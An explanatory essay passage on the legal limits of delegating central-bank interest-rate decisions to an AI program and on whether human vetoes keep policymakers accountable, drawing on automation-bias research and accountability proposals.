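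If a learned policy sets interest rates, it matters who controls its retraining. If the Federal Reserve's governors do, a president who wants lower rates has to persuade them or show cause to remove them. The engineers who maintain the program would not have that protection themselves. If Congress instead put the program in a new agency, with a director removable only for cause, the courts might well strike down the protection because the agency would have no obvious eighteenth-century precedent. The president could then have more control over monetary policy, even if Congress had created the agency to reduce political influence.

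### Can a central bank legally delegate the decision?

Federal law lets the Fed's board of governors delegate many of its functions to its members and employees, administrative law judges or the Reserve banks. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Board’s Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority* (2025) quotes the exceptions, which are rulemaking and functions "pertaining principally to monetary and credit policies". The law does not list software as a permitted recipient, and even if it did, the board could not delegate interest-rate policy to it. The monetary-policy exception matters because the board sets the interest rate the Fed pays on banks' reserves, which is now the Fed's main tool for keeping the policy rate where the committee wants it.

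The committee, which chooses the target for the policy rate, works under other provisions. The law requires it to meet at least four times a year and requires the Reserve banks to follow its directions when they buy and sell securities. The committee's own rules, published on the federal website eCFR, let it delegate an action to its chair or other members "in special circumstances", subject to its instructions.

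A program whose rate decisions were binding would almost certainly need a new law. The committee could try to avoid this by voting once each January to direct the Reserve banks to aim for whatever rate the program produced that year. Members would have made a decision in the sense that they chose the program. But setting the rate is the committee's ordinary work and hardly a special circumstance, and the duty to record votes and reasons in each instance suggests that Congress expected members to decide each time. No court has ruled on such an arrangement.

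Delegating rate decisions to a program would be harder still in the euro area. The statute of the European System of Central Banks, on the legal website Lexaris, makes the Governing Council responsible for monetary policy, including key interest rates, and the Executive Board responsible for carrying it out. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, these are the European Central Bank's two decision-making bodies, and both are made up of people. Because the statute is a protocol to the EU treaties, giving the Council's decision to a program would probably require a treaty change ratified by every member state.

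### Does a veto keep people responsible?

A central bank can already let a program recommend a rate, as long as people vote on it. Whether the vote is a meaningful check depends on how often the voters would notice a bad recommendation, and the best evidence on that comes from other professions.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

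| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, and these figures don't show how they would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

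A rate committee has some advantages over a radiologist working alone. Its members have weeks to prepare, can consult a staff, and argue with one another before voting. But a radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy whether a rating was right, while a committee never sees what would have happened at a different interest rate. Committee members also have a reason to defer to the program whatever their own judgement, because a governor who wrongly overrides it is personally responsible for the mistake, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the program and to everyone else who voted for its recommendation.

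People don't always defer, however. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Inflation forecasts are often wrong, so a committee might trust its program too much in calm years and abandon it after one bad quarter. Its vetoes would then have little to do with the quality of the program's recommendations.

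In *Artificial intelligence*, a speech in Rome, Cipollone (2024) of the European Central Bank gave reasons for keeping humans in charge. One is that accountability and public trust depend on it. Another is that members of the Governing Council compare views of the economy and consider alternative readings of the same data, and careless use of AI could make their thinking more alike. A veto over the AI's recommendation would not protect against that, because members who had all started from it would have fewer alternatives to compare it with.

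Cipollone concluded that humans must stay "firmly in control". Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks what they would control if a system had already affected which trends and risks they considered. Mustacchi therefore wants accountability to begin with the analysis, before the vote. Whenever AI plays a material part, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. The bank would not have to publish every model.

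Recording who reviewed a model's output for each decision would be a sensible extension of the American duty to record reasons, which covers the committee's reasons but not those of the staff and models behind them. Such a record would have been useful for the European Central Bank's inflation forecasting with machine learning, where outsiders can't tell which decisions the model affected. But the reviewers' signatures would not show whether they had checked the output or merely accepted it.

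A committee could get better evidence of the program's influence by having each member write down a preferred rate before seeing the program's, then comparing it with the member's final vote. If members regularly moved towards the program's rate, and the program later proved no more accurate than their first answers, they were deferring too much. Staff could also include a few deliberately flawed recommendations in rehearsals, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many the members caught.

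All of this requires members who can form their own view. An October 2026 argument among American policy economists is relevant here, although it concerned advice to the White House. Furman had said that AI could do much of the daily analysis, and Sahm had worried about where future experts would come from. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, replied with a different objection, which Irwin quotes. He said that a president's advisers have to explain how the latest figures fit the administration's agenda, even the day's trip to Iowa, and that this takes a human skill for reading the room. His objection doesn't carry over well to interest rates, since an independent central bank is supposed to ignore the president's agenda.

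Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it "very, very empowering" for a senior person no longer to depend on anyone else for analysis. At a central bank, that independence could strengthen a chair who wanted to bypass the staff. It could also help a governor who suspected that the official program was wrong, because the governor could test its recommendation against another model the night before the vote.
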